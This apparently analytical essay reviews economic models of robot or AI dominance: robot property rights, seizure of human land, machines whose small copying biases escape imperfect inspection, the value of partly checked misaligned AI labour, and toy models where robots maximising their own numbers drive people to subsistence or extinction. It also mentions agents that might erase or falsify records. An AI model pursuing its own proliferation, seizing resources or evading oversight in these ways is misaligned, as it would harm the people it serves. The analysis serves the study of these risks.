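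The two positions on property are easier to reconcile than they look. At the human maximum, robots earn only their upkeep, so they would have little to lose by attacking. They have a reason to keep the peace only if they get some of the surplus, which means moving away from the human maximum. When *A<sub>m</sub>* is 100, people can give up a great deal and still survive. A compromise could let robots own their earnings and chips while reserving enough land and energy for people.

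Salib and Goldstein would also limit robots' rights. AI systems would have no right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and they could lose property if they bought weapons or political influence. The limit on copying would be especially useful in Korinek's model, because wages fall and land becomes expensive only as robots multiply.

### Whether human ownership would last

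People who hold enough land could still lose it if robots gain the power to take it. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would accept a peaceful division that gave them more. But if robots had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, they could expect about 98 percent. They would then have no reason to leave people more than about 2 percent, unless they gained from trading with people.

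However, robots also have less to gain from attacking as they improve. In Korinek's example, the land supports *A<sub>m</sub>* robots without people and *A<sub>m</sub>* − 2 robots with one unit of people, so sharing the land always means two fewer robots. Taking the land would double the robot population when *A<sub>m</sub>* is 4, but increase it by only 2 percent when *A<sub>m</sub>* is 100. At that point even a modest expected loss should deter an attack. People could try to keep the expected loss high, for instance with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if robots took over, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. They accept that neither expected losses nor trade would restrain a robot that could win without risk and had no use for human work.

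In an interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *48* (2026), Guive Assadi, who works for the automation company Mechanize, argues that robots would respect the property of people who did no useful work and lived entirely on rents and profits, because each robot would fear that its own property might be taken next. He compares these people to Alaska, whose property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, but everyone else's property would then look less safe, and people would have less reason to work and invest. Assadi also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 percent. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the confiscations can explain only part of that collapse.

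Filan objects that robots could draw a line between owners who produce something and owners who produce nothing. Assadi replies that robots become obsolete too. An old robot living on its savings would be in the same position as people, so it should oppose any rule that lets the strong take from those who produce nothing. This reply holds only if robots keep improving and old models fall behind. Filan suggests that old AI systems might be much easier to upgrade than human brains, in which case robots would have less reason to fear becoming obsolete. Assadi answers that people might be upgraded as well, and Filan accepts that a digital copy of a human mind would be about as easy to work on as an AI system.

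Assadi's argument is weakest for land, the kind of property that matters most in Korinek's model. If a government seizes factories, people build fewer of them, but seizing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, which is why economists often favour taxing it. Robots could therefore take people's land without losing much production, provided that they convinced one another that they would seize nothing else. Humans have limited seizures in this way before. In the early nineteenth century, British settlers took Tasmania from its Aboriginal inhabitants while continuing to respect one another's property.

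Owners can also lose their position without losing any property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares today's owners with the landowners of the Industrial Revolution. Industrialists started with much less wealth, but they overtook the landowners because factories earned far more than land and could expand much faster. New forms of capital could overtake today's shares and buildings in the same way. In Korinek's model, however, land and energy become more valuable as robots multiply, because their supply is fixed. Their owners would therefore be safer than owners of today's companies, unless robots found a way to do without the land and energy these people owned.

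Ownership may also give people less control than it appears to. Korinek suggests that large technology companies already resemble artificial agents in that they accumulate wealth and spend heavily on improving themselves, while their shareholders have very limited control. Korinek told Darden School of Business that "intelligence confers power", and that people own and control everything today because nothing on the planet has been more intelligent. If robots became more intelligent than people, human owners might keep their legal titles and votes while robots made every decision that affected the value of those rights.

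In *Dos Capital*, Zvi writes about Trammell and Patel and complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on key assumptions that are unstated and may be false. Any forecast of human wealth after full automation must assume that property titles will still be honoured. Under robot dominance, that assumption becomes a prediction about how robots will behave, and there is less reason to expect restraint towards people who have nothing to trade and no way to deter a seizure. Pueyo doubts that their income would last even without a seizure, because people who live on the profits of automated firms would be "parasitic", and firms that paid them nothing could grow faster.

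## When competition between firms shifts output from people to machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and all the electricity, which is the fixed factor. In the only stable outcome, people consume none of the output, even though nobody steals or breaks a contract and the machines have no plans of their own.

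### How the software divides output

Each firm in the model runs one machine, which consists of hardware and software. The firm chooses how much electricity to buy, but the software determines what the machine makes with it. A single number, *h*, describes the software. The machine first makes up to *h* new machines, each with a copy of its software, and only the output left over becomes consumption goods. Hardware lasts for one round of production, or generation, so the number of machines stays constant only if each makes one new machine.

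A simple production function shows what is at stake. With one unit of electricity and *H* units of machines, let output be

$$Y = \frac{4H}{1+H}.$$

| Machines | Output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one unit of machines. With three units, output is 50 percent higher, but the machines use all of it to replace themselves.

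In a market equilibrium, each machine must leave exactly one successor, which can happen in only two ways. Either the software stops at one (*h* = 1) and people get the rest, or it would make more but machines have become so numerous that each has only enough electricity to make one. In the second case, the price of electricity is zero because firms have no consumption goods to sell to pay for it. The owners of the fixed factor then end up with nothing, whereas in Korinek's model they grow richer as robots multiply.

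### Why small biases escape

Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with an *h* of 1.01. If buyers can see *h* exactly, they can refuse to pay anything for these machines. A firm running an ordinary machine in the example pays 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity, and sells one new machine for 1 and consumption goods for 1, so it breaks even. A firm running a faulty machine could sell only its consumption goods, for 0.99, which doesn't cover its electricity, so it leaves the machine switched off and the error dies out.

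Transparency works only through these price differences. If buyers paid the same for every machine, faulty ones would spread even if everyone could identify them. They would also spread if buyers couldn't tell which machines were faulty, because every machine would then get the same electricity and the faulty ones would leave 1.01 copies each instead of one.

Between these extremes, buyers see a noisy measurement of how many machines a given machine has made. The measurement can be wrong by at most *a* in either direction. An ordinary machine therefore never gives a reading above 1 + *a*, and any higher reading exposes a faulty one. Ely and Szentes consider the case that is worst for the faulty machines, in which all the offspring of an exposed machine are destroyed. Their number still grows each generation by a factor of at least

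$$h \cdot G(1+a-h),$$

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the measurement error is no greater than *x*. The first factor is the number of copies, and the second is the chance of escaping detection.

In a numerical example, *a* is 0.1, and the likelihood of an error falls linearly from its peak at zero to nothing at ±0.1.

| Copies made (*h*) | Chance of detection | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
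| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |

Halving the bias from 2 percent to 1 percent halves the number of extra copies but cuts the chance of detection by three quarters. So when the bias is small enough, the reproductive advantage always outweighs the penalty. In this example, machines with a bias below about 2 percent spread. If measurement were ten times as precise, the limit would fall to about 0.02 percent, but only perfect measurement would bring it to zero.

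No similar process undermines the outcome in which people get nothing. When each machine has only enough electricity to make one successor, software with a higher *h* can't make more than one, and software that leaves some electricity for people makes fewer than one and disappears. Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe the result in *An Economy of AI Agents* as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard proof that competitive markets are efficient.

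### What the result depends on

Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is unstable, but they don't work out how long it would last. In the example, the fastest-spreading bias is about 1 percent. It gives faulty machines a growth rate of half a percent per generation, so they would need about 2,800 generations to multiply a millionfold. With measurement ten times as precise, they would need about 276,000. The theorem holds in both cases, but the instability would be a practical concern only in the first, and only if generations were short.

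The proof also requires that measurement errors become vanishingly rare near the limit. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a bias of 1 percent would have a 5 percent chance of detection and the growth factor would be 0.96, so destroying the exposed offspring would be enough to protect the efficient outcome. Most real measurement errors do tail off, so the requirement is reasonable, but the claim that even the slightest imperfection leads to ruin is too strong. The proof also needs biases to arise in small steps. If software either copied perfectly or failed badly, buyers would catch the failures.

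The assumption that machines pass on their own software is much more doubtful. A developer today can install the same approved version on every robot, so an error in one robot doesn't reach the next. Even if robots did the copying, an inspector could check that each copy matches a registered original without understanding how the software works. This would keep copying errors from spreading, but it would help little with machines that learn or redesign their successors, because their software is supposed to change.

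Recalls could also be much stronger than the one in the model, which destroys only the latest offspring of an exposed machine. An authority that knew which machines ran the same software could recall them all after a single exposure. With 1,000 faulty machines at a bias of 1 percent, the chance that at least one is exposed in a given generation is above 99 percent. Smaller biases would go undetected for longer but spread more slowly. Hadfield and Koh discuss the institutions such recalls would need, including registration of AI agents, records of their behaviour and licences for sensitive work. They also warn that agents might erase or falsify their records.

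Ownership rules would change who has a reason to look for faults. At ordinary prices, a firm loses nothing by running a slightly faulty machine, because it can sell the extra machines. Making the firm liable for what the extra machines' descendants do would give it a reason to investigate, although Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold anyone liable for behaviour they could neither foresee nor control. A single owner of all machines, such as a public fund, would bear the whole loss as consumption fell, but it would still need a way to find the faulty software. A cap on the number of machines wouldn't be enough, because if owners scrapped the surplus at random, biased software would keep increasing its share of the rest.

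### Evidence that selection can do this

Critics have mostly debated a different argument about natural selection, in which Dan Hendrycks predicts that competition will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to Hendrycks, not to Ely and Szentes, whose machines need no such drives. Boudry accepts in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection works in software as well as in living things. In the title of another reply, he calls AI "domesticated, not feral". In domestication, breeders choose which animals reproduce, and the buyers in Ely and Szentes' model do something similar when they reject faulty machines. The buyers fail because they can't see small differences, so domestication protects people only to the extent that breeders can detect such differences.

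Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested selection on real AI agents. Twenty copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their written instructions, answered the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they had done.

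In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid for each token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote. Their answers became about half as long, and accuracy fell to 10 percent. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all surviving agents descended from one founder. Instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" had spread because they saved money. Accuracy fell as answers got shorter because the model calculates better when it writes out its steps.

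The experiment shows that selection can ruin a quality that nobody pays for, without the agents intending it. This resembles the case in which buyers can't see quality at all. But selection improved accuracy where mistakes were expensive. The experiment didn't test the intermediate case, in which buyers check imperfectly. It also provides no evidence that agents would reproduce on their own, because the experimenters copied them.

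### Whether an economy needs human customers

The usual objection to an economy that makes nothing for people is that firms need someone to buy their products, which is a serious point over a few years. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the blogger aleximas describes how automation could move income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to wealthy owners who already have most of what they want. Total spending could then fall and the economy could shrink. The research firm Citrini calls the result "ghost GDP" in a scenario that became prominent in early 2026. Fortune (2026) objects that the scenario assumes the lost wages vanish from the economy for good.

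The income that workers lose goes to somebody else, and owners who don't want more consumption goods can buy machines instead. A slump occurs if they neither consume nor invest. So the objection identifies a danger during the transition, when many firms are still set up to sell to people, but it doesn't show that production must always end in human consumption. Firms already sell a great deal to one another, as when a mine buys trucks or a truck factory buys steel.

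The mathematician John von Neumann described an economy that reinvests everything. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes this economy as a set of processes that turn some goods into others. It is closed, so each period's inputs must come from the previous period's outputs. The objective is to find the largest factor by which all activity can grow in every period, with no value placed on consumption. People matter only if some process needs them, in which case their food is an input, like fuel.

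An example needs only two processes. A robot in a power station produces four units of electricity a year and remains usable. A robot in a factory uses four units, and by the end of the year there are 1.44 robots for each one that started. If 120 robots work in power stations and 100 in factories, a year later there are 120 + 144 = 264 robots and 480 units of electricity. If 144 robots then go to power stations and 120 to factories, the factories need exactly those 480 units. Everything has grown by 20 percent, and this growth can repeat every year without a human customer.

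If people received a fifth of the electricity, growth would slow to about 17.8 percent. After a century, an economy that gave people nothing would be more than six times as large as one that started at the same size and gave them a fifth. Pueyo warns that firms paying people nothing could outgrow the rest, but this assumes that firms generally maximise growth. Real firms have owners who want dividends, so the assumption describes firms whose owners have lost control or prefer growth to income.

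Von Neumann's economy also has no fixed factor, so nothing stops its growth. With limited land or energy, it would reach the machine-only end of Korinek's frontier, where robots' upkeep absorbs all output. A shortage of materials might stop its growth earlier. Pueyo notes that most machines use nonrenewable materials, while human bodies consist of easily obtained elements that nature recycles.

Heavy reinvestment can benefit people as long as they can still decide to stop it. According to "turnpike theorems", the best long-run plan for an economy often stays close to von Neumann's path of fastest growth for much of the time. People who controlled the economy could therefore reinvest for decades and consume more later.

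Machines might also buy things for themselves. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that if AI systems could own property and choose what to consume, measured world output would reflect their preferences as well as people's. Even if that measure stopped growing because people had all they wanted, physical quantities could keep growing rapidly. In the parallel human and AI economies described in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, people's share of the total gradually vanishes even if the AI respects their property, though they don't have to become poorer for this to happen.

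### Production that follows human purchases

An automated economy could instead treat human purchases as its goal. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, describes one with no human workers or managers, in which people "vote" on what it makes by buying things. The economy runs many processes, each at a rate *z<sub>k</sub>*. The amount of good *i* that remains for people is

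$$x_i = \text{Endow}_i + \sum_k z_k\,(\text{Out}_{k,i} - \text{In}_{k,i}),$$

where Endow is the natural supply, and Out and In are what one unit of process *k* makes and uses. The goal is to maximise the value of what people buy, $\sum_i p_i x_i$, at the prices they pay. Goods that people don't buy, such as an engine that goes straight into a car, have a price *p* of zero.

Engines are still useful to the planner. Following the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, McAllester gives each of these goods a "shadow price" that reflects how much it helps to make things people do buy. Production is optimal, meaning no small change would improve it, exactly when shadow prices exist at which every active process breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. Separate AI agents pursuing profit at these prices could therefore do the work of a central planner.

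The rule would spare people the bad outcome in the machine example. With three units of machines, one more machine uses 1 unit of output and adds only 0.25, so the planner would let the stock shrink. The stock would stop shrinking at one unit, where another machine adds as much output as it uses and people's consumption is highest. Under the same rule, von Neumann's robots would have value only if their output eventually reached a human buyer.

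But McAllester's rule describes software that serves people, while Ely and Szentes ask whether such software would survive competition, so the two results don't contradict each other. McAllester derives a condition for an economy at one moment and leaves open whether an automated system would keep to the goal as technology changed. If the processes ran on software that copied itself with small errors, the best plan would be as vulnerable as the efficient market was.

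Human purchases are also an imperfect guide to what people value. Rich people's spending influences production more than poor people's, and people with no income have no influence, so McAllester suggests that equal basic incomes would make prices reflect human values better. Hadfield and Koh add that when AI agents shop on people's behalf, prices still reflect what people want if the agents' mistakes are independent and average out in a large market. But if many agents share a bias, or a seller manipulates them, the economy will produce things people don't want. Under robot dominance, robots could also count themselves as customers, which would direct production towards whatever they bought.

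### When machines take more than they add

An economy may fall between serving people and ignoring them, with AI systems that both do useful work and waste resources. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) look for the point at which the waste outweighs the useful work. They call the relationship symbiosis before that point and parasitism beyond it.

In their model, people can afford to check only a share *s<sub>v</sub>* of what AI agents do. Alignment, τ, measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. Work that is both unchecked and misaligned uses up resources without producing anything people want, for example software that passes every test but contains a hidden fault. With *L<sub>a</sub>* units of AI labour, the loss is

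$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)\,L_a.$$

This loss comes out of the same output that people could otherwise consume or invest.

An extra unit of AI labour adds *m s<sub>v</sub>* to output, where *m* is the marginal product of checked work, and it adds (1 − τ)(1 − *s<sub>v</sub>*) to the loss. The two are equal when alignment is

$$\tau_{\text{crit}} = 1 - \frac{m\,s_v}{1-s_v}, \qquad m = (1-\varphi)\,\alpha\,\frac{Y}{L_m}.$$

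*Y* is output, and *L<sub>m</sub>* is the amount of work that metrics can capture, whether people or checked agents do it. The exponent α measures how much this work contributes to labour as a whole, and 1 − φ measures how much labour contributes to output. Catalini and colleagues leave out 1 − φ when they state the threshold, but their production function implies it. Leaving it out makes the threshold look easier to meet than it is.

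If *m* is 0.3, the formula gives these values.

| Share of AI work people can check | Alignment needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.30 |
| 80% | None |

Agents must be almost perfectly aligned to be worth having when people can check little of the work. This threshold falls as people can check more, and even badly aligned agents are worth having when people can check most of it. The threshold also rises as the number of agents grows, because each additional unit of checked work then adds less. If *m* falls to 0.15 while people still check half the work, the alignment needed rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

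The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the formula assumes that each unit of unchecked, misaligned work destroys exactly one unit of output, whereas a real failure could do almost no damage or bring down a power grid. The direction of the effects is more credible, and so is the explanation of why firms might cross the threshold. With half the work checked and alignment at 0.5, an extra agent adds 0.15 to output and wastes 0.25. A firm that bears only a tenth of that waste still gains 0.125, so it keeps adding agents while others bear the rest.

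Catalini and colleagues would therefore make firms pay for the damage, through strict liability or compulsory insurance, and require tamper-evident records of what agents did. They warn against relying on AI to check AI, because similar systems tend to miss the same errors. The share of agents' work that people can check may also shrink over time, since automating junior jobs removes the experience people need to become expert checkers.

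Whether the lost output counts as waste depends on whose consumption matters. Catalini and colleagues include a parameter, λ, for how much society values what the agents consume. The agents are parasites if λ is zero and successors if it is one. In the second case, a collapse in human consumption could be acceptable if the agents' lives went well enough. The value of λ changes how the outcome is judged, but not how much people have to live on.

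## Working out the results: extinction, subsistence, collapse or prosperity

A complete model of robot dominance needs only a few lines of algebra. The one here is an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, and its equations are not Kotov and Sokhova's. It can end in human extinction, human subsistence, the collapse of both populations, or prosperity.

Each of the *P* people and *R* robots needs one unit of output as upkeep. Each population's income in one round determines its size in the next, so if people together receive 0.5, the next round has 0.5 units of people, where a unit could again be a billion. This is the simplest form of the Malthusian law. It describes robots better than it describes people in rich countries, so the calculation of prosperity holds the number of people constant instead.

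If people and robots are interchangeable, output is

$$Q = (P + 4R)^{1/2},$$

and one robot does the work of four people. If people are indispensable, output is

$$Q = (PR)^{1/3},$$

which is zero without people and also zero without robots. In both cases a fixed factor limits production. The two formulas use different scales. A larger number in one case than in the other therefore means nothing, and only comparisons within a case are informative.

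### A fixed share for people

Let people receive a fixed share σ of output (the letter stood for the elasticity of substitution earlier). In a steady state each population equals its income, so *P* = σ*Q* and *R* = (1 − σ)*Q*. Putting these into the interchangeable formula and squaring it gives

$$Q^2 = \sigma Q + 4(1-\sigma)Q = (4-3\sigma)\,Q,$$

so that

$$Q = 4 - 3\sigma, \qquad P = \sigma(4-3\sigma).$$

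If people receive one third of output, output is 3, which supports one unit of people and two of robots. The land would also support one unit of people without robots, so at this share robots don't change the size of the human population. The human population is largest, at 1.33 units, when people receive two thirds. A share of 1 percent supports 0.04 units. No positive share leads to extinction, because the same share provides more for each person as the population shrinks.

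Comparing only an economy's starting point with its steady state can hide a famine in between. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of people and no robots, and robots then arrive and take two thirds of output. Output is 1 at first, so two thirds of the people starve in the first round. As robots multiply and output grows, the human population recovers to 0.58, 0.76 and 0.87 in the following rounds and approaches 1 again.

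In the indispensable case the same substitution gives

$$Q^3 = \sigma(1-\sigma)\,Q^2,$$

and therefore

$$Q = \sigma(1-\sigma), \qquad P = \sigma^2(1-\sigma), \qquad R = \sigma(1-\sigma)^2.$$

Output is now highest when people get half of it. If people's share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the number of robots also falls, from 0.081 to 0.0098, or by almost 90 percent. When people and robots are interchangeable, the same cut raises the number of robots from 3.33 to 3.93.

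### A larger allotment for each robot

Robots might instead fix what each individual receives. Let each robot get *m* times as much as each person, with *m* above 1. People's share of output is then

$$\sigma = \frac{P}{P + mR},$$

which shrinks whenever robots become more numerous relative to people. And they always do, because each robot's income is *m* times a person's while their upkeep is the same. The number of robots per person is multiplied by *m* in every round. When people have just enough to keep their number constant, robots have more than enough and keep growing, and their growth pushes people below subsistence.

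If people and robots are interchangeable, people die out and four units of robots remain. If people are indispensable, both populations dwindle to nothing. For example, if *m* is 2 and each population starts at 0.125 units, after two rounds the human population has fallen by more than half, to 0.048, while the robot population has risen to 0.192. Robots that watched only their own numbers would not yet have seen anything wrong. After five rounds there are 0.003 units of people and 0.110 of robots, and after ten rounds there are 0.000007 and 0.007.

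*Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) contains the same mechanism in a model of human societies, where commoners do all the productive work and an elite controls the stored wealth. Each member of the elite consumes κ times as much as a commoner. In one kind of collapse, the growing elite leaves too little for the commoners, the workforce disappears, and the elite starves last. Because its members consume more, the elite also notices the famine later. If κ is 10, it notices no famine until stored wealth has fallen to a tenth of the level at which commoners begin to starve.

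HANDY has a second kind of collapse, in which people exhaust their natural resources. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) calls this the predictable kind. The illustrative model does not include it because its fixed factor never wears out.

Akhavan and Yorke (2019) prove in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* that these collapses don't depend on the particular equations. Given a technical smoothness condition, both groups must die out whenever four conditions hold: their numbers stay within some limit, the elite's growth rate is never below the commoners', the elite still grows at moments when the number of commoners is constant, and the elite can't outlive the commoners. Both groups died out even in a simulation that began with a thousand commoners for every member of the elite. With robots as the elite, the indispensable case in continuous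 time meets all four conditions, but the interchangeable case fails the last one, which is why robots survive there.

Unequal upkeep changes the threshold for *m*. If a person needs *s<sub>P</sub>* and a robot needs *s<sub>R</sub>*, robots stop growing when each receives *s<sub>R</sub>*, which leaves each person *s<sub>R</sub>*/*m*. People survive in the interchangeable case only if this covers their upkeep:

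$$m \le \frac{s_R}{s_P}.$$

For example, if a robot needs five times as much as a person, people die out when *m* is 6 and robots die out when *m* is 4. Both can survive only when *m* is exactly 5.

In the indispensable case, people and robots both die out at any other value of *m*, because production needs both. Motesharrei and colleagues find a similarly exact condition for an unequal society. With their typical birth and death rates, an elite that consumes 1.25 times as much as commoners can coexist with them only if the elite's birth rate is 2 percent a year and the commoners' is 3 percent.

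An exact balance like this won't occur by chance, but somebody could maintain it by adjusting *m*. The collapse therefore requires robots that stick to the rule while their numbers fall. Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge that holding κ constant is a limitation, and Akhavan and Yorke doubt that their result applies to societies that can plan their population and resource use. Capable robots could presumably plan too. Collapse is easier to imagine if no robot is in charge and millions each claim a standard allotment.

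### Robots that maximise their own number

Robots that do plan might choose whichever share leaves the most robots in the long run. In the interchangeable case the number of robots is

$$R = (1-\sigma)(4-3\sigma).$$

Both factors shrink as σ rises, so robots do best by giving people nothing, which leaves four units of robots and no people. In the indispensable case

$$R = \sigma(1-\sigma)^2, \qquad \frac{dR}{d\sigma} = (1-\sigma)(1-3\sigma),$$

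and the number of robots is highest when σ is one third. There are then 4/27 units of robots and 2/27 of people. Output is 6/27, and people's third of it is 2/27, which gives each person exactly one unit. People survive, at subsistence.

Both results follow from the same principle. In a steady state, output that people don't need for their upkeep supports robots, so robots gain from an additional person as long as that person's marginal product covers her upkeep. In the indispensable case, the marginal product is *Q*/(3*P*), which equals 1 at the robots' optimum. In the interchangeable case, it is only 1/8 when there are four units of robots and no people, as in Korinek's all-robot economy. Robots would keep people there only if a person's upkeep were below 1/8.

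People could be numerous in that exception. If each person needed and received a sixteenth of what a robot uses, robots would do best with about 5.3 units of robots and 43 of people.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) explains human autocracy in a similar way. Roving bandits take everything and move on, so nobody has a reason to produce. A bandit who holds a territory can collect more by taking only part of what people produce and protecting them from other thieves. Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects mostly preferred his heavy taxes to the bandits he suppressed. Such a ruler protects his subjects as a rancher protects cattle, but sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue.

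Olson's ruler also pays for public goods. If he receives a third of national income, he keeps spending until the last unit spent adds three units to that income. Robots that received two thirds of output would stop when the last unit added 1.5 units, so they would pay for a good deal of medicine or flood protection if it made people productive enough. The analogy is incomplete. Olson's subjects produce less under high taxes because they lose the incentive to work, whereas people in the illustrative model produce less only because fewer of them are alive.

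In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) prove that a ruling majority which earns a large enough share of its country's market income takes nothing from the minority. Such a majority holds back because taking from others would shrink the economy in which it earns its own living. In the interchangeable case, robots that did nearly all the work would lack this reason to hold back, because their economy hardly shrinks without people.

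Robots could get human labour by paying for it or by forcing people to work. *Slavery and other property rights* (Lagerlöf, 2006) models an elite that chooses whichever arrangement is most profitable. Slaves receive only subsistence but need guards, who must also be fed, while free workers earn their marginal product and need no guards. Where people are plentiful, competition lowers the free wage and makes slavery less profitable than hiring. At the robots' optimum in the indispensable case, the free wage is already down to subsistence, so using guards would only waste resources.

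The incentive to use force changes if people have few children and become scarce. If the population halves to 1/27 of a unit and robots still pay people their marginal product, output is 0.157 and each person earns 1.41. Force would then be profitable if guarding one person cost less than about 0.41. In Lagerlöf's model, very sparse populations escape slavery because too few people are available as guards, but robots could do the guarding. Low fertility can therefore raise people's income under robot dominance only if robots cannot or will not use force.

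### From subsistence to prosperity

To allow for prosperity, hold the human population at one unit in the interchangeable case, and let each robot do the work of *A* people instead of four. Robots still multiply until their income just covers their upkeep, so *R* = (1 − σ)*Q* and

$$Q^2 = 1 + A(1-\sigma)\,Q.$$

For large *A*, output is close to *A*(1 − σ), and each person receives σ*Q*. When *A* is 4, a 1 percent share gives each person 0.04, far below subsistence, and a 10 percent share gives 0.39. When *A* is 100, a 1 percent share gives 0.99, which is about subsistence, and a 10 percent share gives 9.

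The exact share that provides subsistence is 1/(*A* − 1), which falls from one third to about 1 percent as productivity *A* rises from 4 to 100. (The corresponding share of land was 2 percent, because only half of output is rent.) If the human population were Malthusian, a 10 percent share at *A* = 100 would instead support about nine units of people, each at subsistence.

Mohseni accepts that growth makes people easy to support, but points out that it doesn't give an AI that is indifferent to them any reason to support them. In the illustrative model, when *A* is 100, keeping people at subsistence again reduces the robots' 100 units by only two, but giving people a 10 percent share reduces them by 19. The loss is more than a tenth because fewer robots also produce less. Robots that cared only about their own number would refuse to support people even at subsistence.

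Being indispensable doesn't make people prosperous either. If robots in the indispensable case became 25 times as productive and kept maximising their own number, both populations would grow 25-fold and people would still get a third of output, or one unit each. Holding the number of people constant wouldn't help by itself, since robots that gave people only their upkeep would keep the surplus. People would also need a larger share of output. With their number held at 2/27, raising their share from one third to one half would increase their income to 1.3 units each and reduce the number of robots by 35 percent.

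The results so far fit in one table. Except in the last row, human numbers follow income.

| How robots divide output | People and robots interchangeable | People indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| People get a fixed share σ | Subsistence, with *P* = σ(4 − 3σ) | Subsistence, with *P* = σ²(1 − σ) |
| Each robot gets *m* times a person's income (*m* above 1) | Extinction of people; 4 robots remain | Collapse of both |
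| Robots maximise their own number | Extinction of people; 4 robots remain (unless a person's upkeep is below 1/8) | Subsistence, with *P* = 2/27 and *R* = 4/27 |
| People get a fixed share and their number stays constant | Prosperity if σ is above 1/3 (with *P* = 1 and *A* = 4) | Prosperity if σ is between 0.33 and 0.91 (with *P* = 2/27) |

Indispensable people get so little because production needs them only as a group, as in Korinek and Suh's model. If half of them stop working, output falls by only about a fifth. Mohseni proves more generally that when several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it could have kept without a deal. A coalition that controlled the whole supply could demand more, and its members might then do well while everybody else remained poor.

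If robots had nearly all the bargaining power, even people who bargained together might get only enough to keep working. Robots' need for people can secure human survival, but people need more than subsistence to prosper. They will get it only if robots value them for their own sake or if they have enough bargaining power to demand it.

### How far ahead robots plan

Robots that maximise their long-run number are very patient. To see what impatience does in the indispensable case, suppose that robots care about percentage changes in their number and value a change one round later at only a fraction δ of the same change now. Let *a* be the value to them of having 1 percent more people, and *b* the value of having 1 percent more robots. Either change raises output by a third of a percent, and so raises both populations by a third of a percent in the next round. Extra robots also count for themselves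 straight away. Therefore

$$a = \frac{\delta(a+b)}{3}, \qquad b = 1 + \frac{\delta(a+b)}{3}.$$

Robots choose the share that maximises *a* ln σ + *b* ln(1 − σ). The solution is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which the first equation turns into

$$\sigma = \frac{\delta}{3}.$$

Perfectly patient robots give people one third, as before. If δ is one half, people get one sixth, and the steady state has 69 percent fewer people and 22 percent fewer robots than with perfect patience. Each person still receives one unit. If δ is zero, robots take everything. Their number rises by half in the next round, and then production stops for good.

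Moderate impatience has a large effect if rounds are long. If a round lasts about 25 years, the time it takes to raise a new generation of workers, robots that discounted the future by 5 percent a year would value a change one round ahead at about 28 percent of what it would be worth to them now. People would get 9 percent of output. Compared with the outcome under patient robots, the human population would be about 90 percent smaller and the robot population about half as large.

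Expecting to lose power soon has a similar effect. In Olson's account, a ruler who expects a short reign gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield before he loses power. Robots that expected newer models to replace them within a few years would be in the same position, unless they cared about their successors.

Dividing control among robots is also dangerous for people. Every robot that depends on people's work benefits when they are fed, but only the robot that feeds them gives up resources, so each would rather leave it to others. Olson's roving bandits ruin the villages they live off for the same reason. The model's result that people receive a third of output therefore depends on robots acting as one or being forced to contribute.

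### When robots learn to replace people

Robots may need people today and learn to do without them later. A version of the indispensable case can represent this gradually. Let output be

$$Q = P^{\beta} R^{2/3-\beta},$$

where β measures how much production depends on people. It starts at one third, which gives the original formula, and falls as robots learn. As long as β is above zero, output without people is zero. A person's marginal product is β*Q*/*P*, and robots that maximise their own number keep people until this falls to 1. People's share of output is therefore β, and output in the steady state is

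$$Q = \beta^{3\beta}(1-\beta)^{2-3\beta}.$$

As β falls from one third to 0.1, the number of people falls from 0.074 to 0.042, while the number of robots rises from 0.148 to 0.377. When β reaches 0.01, there are 0.009 units of people and 0.845 of robots. The human population has then fallen by almost 90 percent, even though people are strictly indispensable throughout. If robots also became more productive in other ways, the human population could grow for a while despite its shrinking share, but it would still reach zero when β did.

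If the change were sudden, the robots would instead stop paying people who were still doing essential work. Income in one round supports the workers of the next, so robots that expect not to need people in the next round have no reason to feed them in this one. In reality, the robots would probably cut spending on children first, because a technician might be useful for another ten years, but a child born today couldn't replace her for twenty.

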